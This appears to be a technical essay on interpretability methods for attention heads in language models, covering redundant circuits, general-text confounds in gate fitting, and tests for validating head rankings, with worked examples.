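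Next-token loss has no such cut-off, because keeping each additional useful component lowers the loss a little further. Gates fitted to the loss should therefore vary less from run to run than sets chosen by accuracy, unless the penalty on open gates outweighs these small gains.

### A proof with two pathways

Researchers often prefer the smallest set that works, but several sets can be equally small. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with networks tiny enough to check every candidate. In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, many sets reproduced the network's behaviour without error.

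*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that preferring small sets isn't enough to determine which set to choose. The model in the proof has an input X that is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The candidates are the four subsets of A and B, and any component outside the chosen subset is set to 0.

1. On ordinary inputs, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the model exactly. The empty set fails whenever X is 1.
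2. {A} and {B} are equally small. Swapping the names of A and B leaves the model unchanged, so any rule that treats the two components alike must rate {A} and {B} the same.
3. Now set X to 0 and force A to be 1. The real model outputs 1. The candidate {B} has no working A, so it predicts 0 and is wrong. Forcing B to be 1 rules out {A} in the same way.
4. Only {A, B} predicts the result of every intervention.

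Plain removal would also work here. If a researcher sets A to zero while X is 1, the candidate {A} predicts an output of 0, but the real model still outputs 1 because of B. To apply the same test to gates when a fit keeps only A, a researcher can close A's gate in the intact model and leave the other heads on. A small change in the loss suggests that the model has another way to do the task, or that A never contributed much.

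The proof favors {A, B}, but an engineer who wants the smallest working model can keep either component alone. For someone explaining the model, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting that either pathway is enough, instead of presenting one as the mechanism. The remedy is harder to apply to a real model because the proof relies on knowing which components to intervene on. Finding suitable interventions is an open problem in large networks, where two pathways may be interchangeable on some inputs but not others.

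### Searching for a second set on purpose

Different seeds may keep finding similar sets even when very different ones would work. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different sets deliberately. They worked with the connections between components rather than whole heads, and fitted an on/off gate for each of the roughly 32,500 connections in GPT-2. After finding one set R, they ran the search again with an extra penalty:

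objective = task loss + λ_s × sparsity + λ_c × completeness + λ_o × overlap

The sparsity term penalises keeping many connections, and the completeness term favours sets without which the rest of the model does badly. The overlap term is

overlap = (1 / number of connections) × Σ_{e in R} (gate value of connection e before rounding to on or off)

so it gets larger as the new search reuses more of R.

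The same penalty works for heads. Suppose an initial fit kept A from the two interchangeable heads. A new fit charges 0.1 for each open gate, as before, and a further 0.3 for using A again:

| Open gates | Loss | Usual penalty | Penalty for reusing A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

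The new fit keeps B instead of A. If A had no substitute, closing it would raise the loss by 2.0 and reduce the penalty by only 0.4, so the fit would keep A again. The penalty can therefore show which heads are replaceable, while rerunning the fit with different seeds shows this only by luck.

For the task of completing a sentence with the right name, Chen and colleagues found one set of 1,158 connections and another of 1,289. The model chose the right name every time when they kept either set and set the rest of the model to zero. The sets shared 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Without the overlap penalty, two sets found for this task with different seeds overlapped by 18.5%. The method also found pairs with little overlap for eight other tasks, though accuracy was sometimes a few points below 100%.

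In 20 searches with the penalty, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one set, but only 11 appeared in every set. As in the example with ten jobs, a shrinking intersection shows that no connection is in every set, but it doesn't show how many different mechanisms there are.

The 4.1% figure also makes the two sets look more different than they are. They share 96 connections, about twice the 46 expected for random sets of these sizes. More importantly for studying heads, the two sets include many of the same components. Each contains about 70% of all components, and their overlap in components is 64.2%, compared with about 54% for random sets of that size. The sets differ mostly in how information passes between components.

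The two sets also aren't independent pathways like A and B in the proof. When Chen and colleagues removed one set and left everything else in place, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing, even though most of the other set remained. Either the few shared connections are essential, or the many leftover connections disrupt what remains of the other set.

### A set of three connections

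There is some evidence that the shared connections matter. Chen and colleagues compared their sets and found three common connections that produced the right name 86.7% of the time on their own. These lead from the input to the first MLP block, from there to head L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. When they excluded all three from the search, they couldn't find an accurate set for the whole task. They could find accurate sets without them after splitting the task by the order of the two names, so even these connections are replaceable for each kind of sentence.

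L10H7 is the head that suppresses copying, which suggests how such a small set can work. The set includes no connections that determine where L10H7 attends, so the head presumably attends to every word equally. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John appears twice and Mary once. A head that lowers a name's logit for each occurrence would lower John's more, so the model would prefer Mary. If this is right, the three connections rely on how often each name appears, whereas the intact model also has heads that attend to "Mary" and copy it. So a set can be sufficient for a task without showing how the full model normally does it.

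The choice of loss also affected how much the sets varied. Chen and colleagues ran another method with two losses. When the loss required matching the full model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary, the two least similar sets for the name task overlapped by 34%. With a task-specific cross-entropy loss, the lowest overlap was 6.4%. Next-token loss is also a cross-entropy, so gates fitted to it may vary more than gates fitted to match the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary.

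### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why sets with little overlap exist. It makes three main assumptions:

- Connections add their contributions to the residual stream, and the model has no rescaling step.
- Each connection's effect on the logits stays the same whichever other connections are present, apart from a small error.
- The full model's preferred token leads all others by a margin of at least γ on every prompt, and the smaller models' logits stay within γ/2 of the full model's.

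The argument then relies on counting. Each set of connections produces a list of logit changes, with one number for every logit on every prompt. If we divide the space of possible lists into small cells and there are more sets than cells, at least two sets must fall in the same cell and so have nearly the same effect. If there are enough sets per cell, some pair in the same cell must also have little overlap. The margin guarantees that small differences in logits don't change any answers.

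The counting condition becomes hard to meet as the number of prompts grows. The proof uses a simplified graph with one connection per head or MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 156 connections. There are about 6 × 10^45 possible sets of 78 connections, more than for any other set size. If no connection changes a logit by more than the width of a cell, there are up to 157 cells for each logit on each prompt. With two logits per prompt, ten prompts give about 10^44 cells, but eleven give about 10^48, more than the number of sets. A larger graph allows more prompts, but each extra prompt still multiplies the number of cells.

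The counting step also shows only that two sets behave alike, and both could be wrong in the same way. The theorem assumes that they match the full model. It therefore gives a possible reason for what Chen and colleagues found, but the experiments are much stronger evidence that such sets exist in GPT-2.

### Redundancy and distributed computation

Both redundancy and distributed computation can make single heads look unimportant. Redundancy means that any one of several small sets of heads is enough, while in distributed computation many heads each contribute a little and no small set is enough.

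Suppose that 200 heads each lower the loss by 0.01 nats, for a total of 2.0. This is the same total as for A and B. The two cases look different in the gates:

| | Two interchangeable heads | 200 heads that each help a little |
|---|---|---|
| Gates open after a weak downward push | One | All 200 |
| Same gates open with every seed? | No | Yes |
| Rise in loss from removing one head | 0 | 0.01 |
| Rise in loss as more heads go | None, then 2.0 at once | Steady |

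Which heads are kept depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. The gate settings estimated earlier kept any head that lowered the loss by more than about 0.0004 nats, so all 200 would stay open. A penalty of 0.1 per open gate would close all 200, because it is ten times the reduction in loss from each head. The fit would still keep one of A and B. A strong penalty can therefore remove a distributed ability completely and leave a small set of heads that seems to explain the model. Fitting the gates at several penalty strengths would reveal this, since the loss would rise sharply as the 200 heads were removed.

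Nam and colleagues find that maths looks more distributed than syntax, with more heads open overall and more of them open in every run. They suggest that small, redundant sets are enough for syntax, while maths needs a larger and more consistent group. But if the English, the LaTeX and the arithmetic in a worked solution each depend on their own small group of heads, many gates will stay open even though no single ability is distributed.

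Real models can also combine redundancy with distributed computation. If any 60 of 100 similar heads are enough, each fit keeps many heads open, which suggests distributed computation, but the set differs between runs, which suggests redundancy. Looking only at the number of open gates or only at how much they vary would miss one of the two patterns.

### Evidence for a single circuit

Not every search finds alternatives. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models predict whether a sentence continues with a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a thing, such as a storm. They used gradients to rank connections and kept the smallest set that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence.

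They then removed that set and searched again. The best new set recovered less than 0.05% of the difference in every model. Even when they removed just the top 20 connections, new searches recovered only 1.6% to 5.6%. When they repeated the original search with three seeds and different examples, the sets overlapped by 80% to 100%.

This is good evidence that some connections have no substitute on this task, but it conflicts less with the results of Chen and colleagues than it seems. Punzo and colleagues prohibited any reuse of the original connections, whereas Chen and colleagues only penalised it and found two sets that shared 96 connections. If every working set has to include a few common connections, prohibiting those connections will make it look as if there is only one set. The link from the input to the first MLP block was one of the highest-ranked in the animacy study and is also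 one of the three connections that Chen and colleagues couldn't exclude from the whole name task.

The stability across seeds is weaker evidence. The ranking scores each connection by gradients and has no random gates, so two interchangeable connections would get the same scores in every run. The ranking can therefore be repeatable without being the only one that works. Punzo and colleagues note that their test doesn't rule out a backup spread over many connections.

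*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* accepts that many sets work but argues that they can all carry out the same computation. The researchers gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D" and later has to follow "A B C" with "D". They extracted 75 sets of connections, using tokens of different frequencies. Even with tokens from the same frequency range, repeated searches found sets that overlapped by only 39% to 80% on average, depending on the model.

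The differences had little effect on what the sets could do. Some connections appeared only in sets for one frequency range. Adding them to the connections common to all ranges improved accuracy on other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. Swapping internal activations between frequency ranges also suggested that the models represented the information the same way. To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

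The study also shows that the common part can be defined too strictly. Connections found for all five kinds of input recovered only 14% to 71% of the sets' accuracy, and less in larger models. Those found for most kinds recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Taking the minimum over runs would therefore have discarded much of the mechanism that a majority vote kept. This result is more favourable to combining runs than the example with three interchangeable heads, presumably because few jobs in these models had several equally good substitutes.

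It is unclear whether the sets found by Chen and colleagues also share one mechanism. They measured accuracy and overlap, but swapping activations between prompts would give better evidence of what each set computes. The high overlap in components suggests that the two large sets may do much the same thing through different connections. The three-connection set seems to use a shortcut instead, and sentences in which both names appear equally often could test this.

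## Telling the capability from general text prediction

A head's gate can stay open in every fit even if the head has little to do with the capability being studied. Predicting a maths solution takes grammar, formatting and copying as well as arithmetic, and a head that helps with any of these can lower next-token loss.

### What a worked solution rewards

Suppose the question is "Pens cost 3 dollars each. How much do 14 pens cost?" and the target text is this solution, where dollar signs mark the start and end of a formula:

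`To find the total cost, we multiply the price by the number of pens: $14 \times 3 = 42$. The answer is $\boxed{42}$.`

If every word, number, symbol and punctuation mark is one token, the solution has 34 tokens:

| What the model needs | Tokens | Number | Gain per token that keeps a gate open |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | "To find the total cost, we", "the price by the number of pens:", "The answer is" and two full stops | 20 | 0.0007 nats |
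| LaTeX | Four dollar signs, `\times`, `=`, `\boxed` and its two brackets | 9 | 0.0015 nats |
| Copying | 14, 3 and the second 42 | 3 | 0.0045 nats |
| Choosing the operation | "multiply" | 1 | 0.014 nats |
| Calculating | The first 42 | 1 | 0.014 nats |

The last column uses the earlier estimate that a gate stays open if its head lowers the mean loss by about 0.0004 nats, and assumes that the head helps only the tokens in that row. To keep its gate open, a head that helps with English has to raise the probability of each English token by only 0.07%, while a head that helps only with the multiplication has to raise the probability of the first 42 by 1.4%.

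The second 42 is the answer a teacher would mark, but the model doesn't need to calculate it. The loss is measured with the true preceding tokens as input, so the model can copy the number from the previous sentence. In this example, scoring only the boxed answer would mostly select heads that copy rather than heads that do arithmetic.

Nam and colleagues acknowledge that even a minimal set of facilitating heads for math solutions must support English comprehension, mathematical reasoning, step-by-step working and LaTeX. A stronger penalty on open gates doesn't isolate the heads for reasoning, because even a smaller set must include heads needed to write the formulas. The same problem arises in simple tasks. If a prompt gives ten pairs of opposites and then a new word, the model has to work out the task and produce the right antonym, and ordinary gating can't separate the heads for these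 two steps.

### Answer letters

Multiple-choice questions seem to avoid this, since the target can be a single letter. But the loss on that letter still has two parts:

loss = −log P(any option letter) − log P(right letter, given that it is an option letter)

Suppose the model gives the four answer letters a total probability of 0.5, and the right one has 60% of that. The loss is then 1.20 nats, with 0.69 from the total and 0.51 from the right letter's share. A head that raises the total to 0.9 without changing the letters' shares lowers the loss by 0.59 nats, even though the model is no better at picking the right option.

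*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found that MLP blocks raised the logits of all the options without favouring one. Attention heads had more effect on which option the model chose, but only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer contributed noticeably to any option letter, and some promoted particular letters. If B happened to be the answer to most of the fitting examples, a head that promotes B would look useful.

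A model can also identify the correct option and still choose the wrong letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) separates deciding which option is correct from symbol binding, which is matching that option to its letter. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identified heads that attend strongly to option labels on one set of questions about images, then examined the same heads on another set. On both sets, models were more accurate with the label styles that these heads attended to more decisively. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the heads handle the format rather than the content of either dataset.

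### Heads that follow word associations

*Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (Ryu, 2023) found that the head in GPT-2 small with the most influence on one semantic ability also mattered for text in general. The study used phrases such as "the plate that the butler with the cup accidentally shattered". The verb should be harder to predict if "letter" replaces "plate", because a letter can't shatter. The cup is a distractor, because it could shatter but isn't what the butler shattered.

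Ryu found 18 heads, out of the model's 144, in which the verb usually attends more to a plausible noun than to an implausible one. In these heads, the verb attended more to "cup" than to "tie", and also more to "plate" than to "letter", so the heads responded to words that go together whether or not the grammar connected them.

Removing all 18 heads reduced the effect of an implausible object on the verb's loss from 4.81 bits to 0.77, which was no longer statistically significant. (A bit is 0.69 nats.) Removing 18 random heads left an effect of 2.40 bits. This is weaker evidence that the heads process plausibility than it looks, because one head in the first layer accounted for much of the drop. Removing that head alone raised the verb's loss by an average of 2.79 bits across plausible and implausible sentences, more than the 1.89 bits from removing 18 random heads.

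Ryu then measured the loss on a Hans Christian Andersen story. Removing this head raised the average from 5.47 to 7.27 bits per token, making a typical token about 3.5 times less likely. For 95% of heads, the change was under 0.1 bits. (The paper calls these figures perplexities, but its formula gives the average loss.) So the head was important for predicting almost any text. Ryu replaced its output with zeros, and some of the damage may come from the replacement itself, especially since the head is in the first layer and every later layer can use its output.

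Heads can also respond to the content of a problem more than to its structure. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave people and language models short scenarios such as "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around." The task was to choose where the painting is now. They then used activation patching to compare two kinds of change:

- An abstraction contrast changes the relation, and so the right answer, for instance by replacing "North" with "South".
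- A content contrast changes something irrelevant, for instance by replacing "painting" with "mountain".

They called a head content-sensitive if copying in its output from the content contrasts affected the answer more than copying it in from the abstraction contrasts did. Abstraction-sensitive heads showed the opposite pattern. In Gemma 4 12B, removing the content-sensitive heads by setting them to zero reduced the match between the model's answers and people's far more than removing random heads did. Removing the abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the match less than removing random ones. On average across 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads also reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one more than removing abstraction-sensitive heads did, though this evidence was weaker.

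Scoring the model by how well it matches people favours content-sensitive heads, because people's answers also depend on content. In a scenario where Ali turns on the stove while the coffee is on the table, 79% of participants correctly said that the coffee gets colder. Fewer than 1% answered correctly when the coffee was replaced with stew. The content-sensitive heads also tended to be in earlier layers, and the random heads weren't matched by layer. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from removing heads that more of the model depends on.

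A content-sensitive head can still be a true positive. If a model reaches its answers through associations between familiar objects, the heads that carry those associations are part of how it does the task. But calling them reasoning heads would be misleading if they stop helping when the objects change.

### Heads that help a model recite

Recitation is an extreme case of predicting text without the intended capability. If a model has memorised a worked solution, it can predict its digits without doing the calculation.

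Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro fitted gates to Wikipedia articles and found that these gates removed most of GPT-2 XL's ability to recite memorised passages. They found the same pattern in two Pythia models. The table shows how many of 20,000 memorised passages each model could continue for 32 tokens without a mistake.

| Model | Heads left | Perplexity on WikiText | Passages recited |
|---|---|---|---|
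| Pythia 2.8B, intact | 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| Closed by the fit | 628 | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| Closed at random | 628 | 18.30 | 4,326 |
| Pythia 6.9B, intact | 1,024 | 6.90 | 20,000 |
| Closed by the fit | 650 | 6.73 | 3,500 |
| Closed at random | 650 | 17.20 | 4,751 |

Any serious damage makes a model worse at reciting, so the fall in recitation alone wouldn't show much. Compared with removing heads at random, the fitted gates reduced recitation more but left the model much better at predicting ordinary text. This suggests that many of the closed heads contributed more to recitation than to predicting new text. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, because the two kinds of removal had similar effects on 50-token continuations, and random removal reduced recitation slightly more in GPT-2 XL.

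The models' confidence also fell mainly on memorised passages. In Pythia 2.8B, the top token's lead over the runner-up fell from 8.79 to 3.60 logits on those passages, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on others.

Fitting the gates to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, closed a different, smaller set of heads but still reduced recitation substantially. So there is probably no single small group of recitation heads to exclude. If the model saw the maths solutions during training, gates fitted to them may keep heads that help it recite. Changing the numbers in the problems and recalculating the solutions would reduce this risk.

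### Ablating another task's components

Contrast prompts don't fully solve these problems. Li and Subramani used them instead of next-token loss over whole texts and still found sets of components that were hardly specific to their tasks, so the choice of objective isn't the only cause.

They tested five models on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, completing a sentence with the right name, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and easy and hard science questions, also multiple-choice. For each task, they followed four steps:

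1. Pair each of 1,000 prompts with a similar prompt that has a different answer.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each head and MLP block affects the answer through the difference between the two prompts, and keep the top 10%.
3. Form the task's set from components that were in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts.
4. Set the outputs of the whole set to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts from every task.

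The specificity gap measures how much more a task suffers from losing its own set than from losing another task's:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own set − average accuracy lost by removing another task's set

If removing the addition set lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other sets lowers it by 55 points on average, the gap is 5 points. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. The two scoring methods differ in how they calculate the gradients.

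| Units and scoring method | Outputs set to zero | Outputs set to average |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons, integrated gradients | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons, relevance patching | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros gives similar results, so zero ablation doesn't explain the low gaps for heads and MLP blocks. For most tasks, removing the task's set did more damage than removing a random set with the same numbers of heads and blocks. The sets therefore contained important components, but these were important for other tasks too.

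These averages are weaker evidence about attention heads than they seem. With integrated gradients, the sets in the two Gemma models were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks. Heads made up 51% to 74% of the sets in the two Llama models and the Qwen model, and the gaps were still only −0.6 to 2.7 points, but those sets also included many MLP blocks. If removing the blocks alone makes a model fail at every task, the gap will be near zero even if the heads are task-specific.

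Li and Subramani also compared pairs of tasks and removed only the components that belonged to one task's set and not the other's. For most tasks, this harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task whose components were removed. For addition, however, removing the exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Arithmetic therefore seems to depend on some fairly specific components as well as the shared ones.

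MLP neurons gave much larger gaps, partly because the researchers removed a much smaller share of the model. When they selected the top 30% of neurons for each prompt instead of the top 10%, the gaps fell to 18.1 and 14.8 points. The important neurons also varied from prompt to prompt. A task's set typically covered about 4% of the neurons selected for a single prompt, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and MLP blocks. One likely reason for the difference in specificity is that a head or block can carry several unrelated features, so two tasks may depend on the same head for different reasons.

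### The three heads that every task shared

In Llama 3.2 3B, all six sets had 17 components in common, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. Li and Subramani recorded where these heads attended from the last token of 16 prompts per task:

| Head | Attention to the start marker | Attention to the body of the prompt | What stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H10 | 76% | 10% | Behaves as an attention sink |
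| L9H21 | 42% | 39% | Attends to the option labels of multiple-choice questions more than about 90% of heads do |
| L15H18 | 14% | 74% | Attends to digits in addition, truth values in Boolean logic and names in the name task |

A contrast cancels what stays the same between two prompts, but it doesn't exclude general-purpose heads, because a head that carries many kinds of information will pass on whatever differs. If L15H18 carries both digits and names to the last position, its output changes when either changes, so it will look important for both addition and the name task. Attention patterns alone don't show what a head writes, so these roles are still tentative.

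A contrast can also isolate the wrong capability. For the three multiple-choice tasks, Li and Subramani reordered the options, which changed the letter of the correct answer but not the question or the answer itself. This is a good way to find components that match an answer to its letter, but not necessarily those that retrieve the scientific facts. With relevance patching, the set of components found for the colour questions overlapped with the sets for the science questions by 46% to 86%, perhaps because the tasks share the multiple-choice format.

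The sets depended more on the scoring method than on the task. For the same task, the sets from the two methods overlapped by 23% on average, while the sets from integrated gradients for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

### A few heads can be more specific

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Removing five heads from Llama 3.1 8B badly damaged its performance on maths but barely affected a general score. The method removes random groups of heads, measures accuracy on 100 examples after each removal, then fits a regression to estimate each head's contribution. The regression sets most contributions to zero, which lets it identify the few most important heads with up to 50 times fewer tests than removing heads one by one.

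This conflicts with Li and Subramani less than it seems to. Removing five heads and no MLP blocks leaves most shared components in place, whereas removing about a tenth of all components does not. The study also found "universal heads", whose removal harmed many tasks at once. A model that kept the specific heads but lost most of the others performed poorly. So a few heads can be specific to maths even though the full set that maths requires is not.

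Measuring accuracy also changes which heads rank highly. A head that makes LaTeX commands slightly easier to predict usually doesn't affect the final answer, so it ranks low. But a head that the model needs for any fluent text still ranks highly, because a model that writes nonsense also gets the maths wrong.

### Contrastive gating

Nam and colleagues propose fitting one set of gates to two versions of a task, one to keep and one to forget:

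objective = loss on the version to keep − loss on the version to forget

The fit lowers the first loss and raises the second. As printed, both losses include the same term pushing on the gates, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. The paper specifies a push towards 0, so the code presumably applies the term only once.

Some invented numbers show what the objective can and can't separate:

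| Head needed for | Rise in loss on the version to keep if the gate closes | Rise in loss on the version to forget | Change in objective | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the version to keep | 2 | 0 | +2 | Stays open |
| Only the version to forget | 0 | 2 | −2 | Closes |
| Both, equally | 2 | 2 | 0 | The push decides, so it closes |
| Both, but more for the version to forget | 2 | 5 | −3 | Closes |

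In the last two rows, the fit can close the gate on a head that the retained version needs, because the loss on the forgotten version has no upper limit and can outweigh any damage to the retained one. A closed gate therefore doesn't prove that a head serves only the forgotten version, so a researcher has to check that the model can still do the retained version.

Nam and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with six tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising words, naming capitals, translating English into French, changing present tense to past, and making nouns plural. Each task had two versions. In one, the model had to infer the task from ten examples, and in the other it received an instruction and one example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth, holding out each task in turn. They also did this with the roles of the two versions reversed.

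The held-out task strengthens this design because gates that only suppressed particular words, such as the French translations used for fitting, would not have affected it. But when Nam and colleagues fitted the gates to forget the ten-example version, accuracy on that version of the held-out task fell to zero. When they fitted the gates to forget the instruction version, accuracy on that version also collapsed.

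Keeping the other version was harder. Performance on instructions held up for three of the six tasks, and performance on examples for four. Only translation and the past tense held up in both directions, while antonyms did so in neither. The plural task shows how much the direction can matter:

| Version the gates were meant to keep | Accuracy with ten examples | Accuracy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
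| No gates | 98% | 98% |
| Ten examples | 92% | 0% |
| Instruction | 0% | 21% |

The gates in the last row were supposed to preserve the ability to follow the instruction, but most of it disappeared. Either the instruction and ten-example versions depend on some of the same heads, or the fit traded that ability for a higher loss on the examples. The results show that some heads matter much more for one version than the other, but not that the two abilities are fully separate.

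Another possible explanation is that the gates closed heads that respond to the question-and-answer layout, which all the ten-example prompts shared, rather than heads that infer a task from examples. Holding out a task doesn't rule this out, because the held-out prompts had the same layout. Testing the gates on examples in a different layout would distinguish the two explanations.

To apply the method to the pens problem, a researcher could write a second version of the question that already states the total of 42 dollars. The solution would stay the same, but the model could copy the first 42 instead of calculating it. Gates fitted to preserve performance on this version and reduce it on the original should mainly close heads that help with the multiplication. The method requires paired problems and an idea of which step to isolate, so it gives up part of the appeal of next-token loss.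 Nam and colleagues describe contrastive gating as a step towards a hypothesis-driven approach.

### Replacing next-token loss with a labelled score

Another remedy is to fit the gates to a different objective. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make a model answer a question or say that it doesn't know. They defined a margin as the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer minus the highest among tokens that begin a phrase such as "I don't know". They then fitted the gates to increase this margin on answerable questions and decrease it on unanswerable ones.

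Many general effects cancel under this objective. For example, if a head raises the margin by 3 on both answerable and unanswerable questions, and there are equal numbers of each, closing its gate changes nothing on average. If it raises the margin by 3 on answerable questions but by only 1 on unanswerable ones, closing its gate makes the two kinds harder to tell apart.

The selected sets contained a median of 5.2% of all heads and MLP blocks across ten models, whereas 25.6% to 52.6% of heads were facilitating in the original gating study. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, and Nguyen and colleagues averaged the gates over ten seeds before labelling them.

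A small set of heads isn't necessarily specific to the capability. If unanswerable questions tend to be worded differently, heads that detect the wording could be enough to separate them from answerable ones. The method also needs questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable and a list of ways to decline, so it can't be used on arbitrary text.

### When shared heads are real machinery

Li and Subramani suggest that training may lead models to develop reusable operations, such as retrieving a word or linking a name to a property, and that reusing these operations may help models handle new tasks. If so, researchers shouldn't expect each task to have its own heads, and the shared components would be worth studying in their own right.

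*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) ranked attention heads in models that process images and text by their importance for two tasks, locating an object and judging how objects are arranged. The two lists had little overlap, but removing the heads important for locating objects also greatly reduced accuracy at judging their arrangement. Removing low-ranked heads reduced it much less. A natural explanation is that the model uses some heads to represent the objects and others to compare them. In that case, the drop in accuracy reflects a real dependence between the two tasks.

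Shared heads don't always mean a shared method, though. Li and Subramani describe earlier work in which 78% of the heads found for the name task in GPT-2 Medium were also found for a task about coloured objects. Researchers took such overlaps as evidence that the model uses the same algorithm for both tasks. But addition and science questions also share many components, and they seem to have little in common beyond reading a prompt and producing an answer.

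The reply supports the claim that a model uses a head when it solves maths problems. It doesn't support the claim that the head does maths, or that removing it would take away maths and leave other abilities intact. In the pens problem, a head that carries 14 and 3 from the question to the formula may be essential to the calculation even if it also carries names and dates. An engineer should keep such a head, but it is a poor target for someone trying to disable only arithmetic.

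The argument from reuse is weaker for a head that only helps to write `\boxed`. Without that head, the model could not reproduce this particular solution, but it could presumably still work out that 14 pens cost 42 dollars and write the answer in plain words.

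## Testing a head ranking before relying on it

A ranking based on next-token loss can miss heads that have substitutes and select heads that help predict any text. Checking the ranking against the same loss won't reveal either error, so a researcher needs other measurements before deleting heads or claiming they perform a function.

### Six tests

1. Measure accuracy, or another score that the fit didn't use, on new problems. This catches heads that lower the loss without helping the model get answers right. It takes longer than computing a loss, because the model has to write full answers and someone has to mark them.
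2. Repeat the measurement on held-out prompts in another format. For the earlier problem about 14 pens, that could mean plain text without LaTeX. This catches heads that handle the layout, and the main cost is writing the prompts.
3. Remove random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. This shows how much damage any removal of that size would do. Each random set takes another run over the test problems.
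4. With the selected heads still removed, rank the remaining heads again and remove the new top set too. This catches substitutes, at the cost of a second fit and another round of testing.
5. Repeat the fit with other seeds and other samples of the data. This catches heads that one fit selected by chance. A fit takes only minutes with causal head gating.
6. Measure the damage to unrelated tasks. This catches general-purpose heads, but every extra task needs its own test set and its own runs.

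The first test matters because accuracy can collapse without a jump in loss. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers from several models, then briefly fine-tuned the models on C4 to repair them. As they removed more layers, the loss on other C4 text rose slowly and steadily. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly level, then fell to chance once about half the layers of the Llama 2 models were gone. Without the fine-tuning, the loss jumped at roughly the point where accuracy fell. The loss therefore missed the collapse only after the models had trained on similar text, and fitting gates to a text is also a form of training on it. Accuracy on school maths problems fell with any amount of pruning, so the choice of accuracy test matters too.

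For the third test, 20 random sets are enough for a basic significance test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the formula for comparing a result with B random alternatives:

p = (1 + number of alternatives that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random sets does as much damage as the selected heads, p is 1/21, or 0.048. With ten sets, p can't go below 0.09.

Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation is one way to do the fourth test. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) instead stops substitutes from responding by holding some later heads at their outputs from the intact model. On the name task in GPT-2 small, an ordinary removal test gave the backup heads a score of 0.74 and the main name movers only 0.14. With later components held fixed, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. But holding all later heads fixed while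 ranking made the rankings worse in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Qwen3 1.7B it improved only their specificity.

For the sixth test, Vaidyanathan and colleagues combine the damage to all tasks in one score:

net = min(1, damage to own task) − average over other tasks of max(0, damage to that task)

Damage is scaled so that replacing the outputs of all heads counts as 1. Suppose removing a set of heads does 0.8 damage to its own task and 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2 to three others. The improvement on the last task counts as zero, so it can't offset the harm to the other two, and the net score is 0.8 − (0.1 + 0.3 + 0)/3 = 0.67.

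### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a gate fit on worked maths solutions selects 60 of a model's 1,024 heads. A researcher tests them on 500 new arithmetic problems and measures the loss on web pages that contain no arithmetic. The table shows three possible outcomes, all invented. Each entry gives the arithmetic accuracy, then the loss on the web pages in nats.

| Heads | Capability-specific set | General-text set | Redundant set |
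|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 80%, 2.50 | 80%, 2.50 | 80%, 2.50 |
| Selected heads removed | 12%, 2.54 | 9%, 4.10 | 77%, 2.53 |
| Matched random set removed | 76%, 2.56 | 75%, 2.57 | 76%, 2.56 |
| Only the selected heads kept | 66%, 6.20 | 3%, 3.10 | 68%, 6.30 |

In the first outcome, removing the selected heads ruins arithmetic but harms performance on general text no more than removing random heads does. Li and Subramani express necessity as a share of the intact accuracy, which here gives (76 − 12)/80 = 80%. The model can also solve most of the arithmetic problems with only the selected heads kept. It therefore needs these heads much more for arithmetic than for ordinary prose, although they might also matter for something untested, such as dates.

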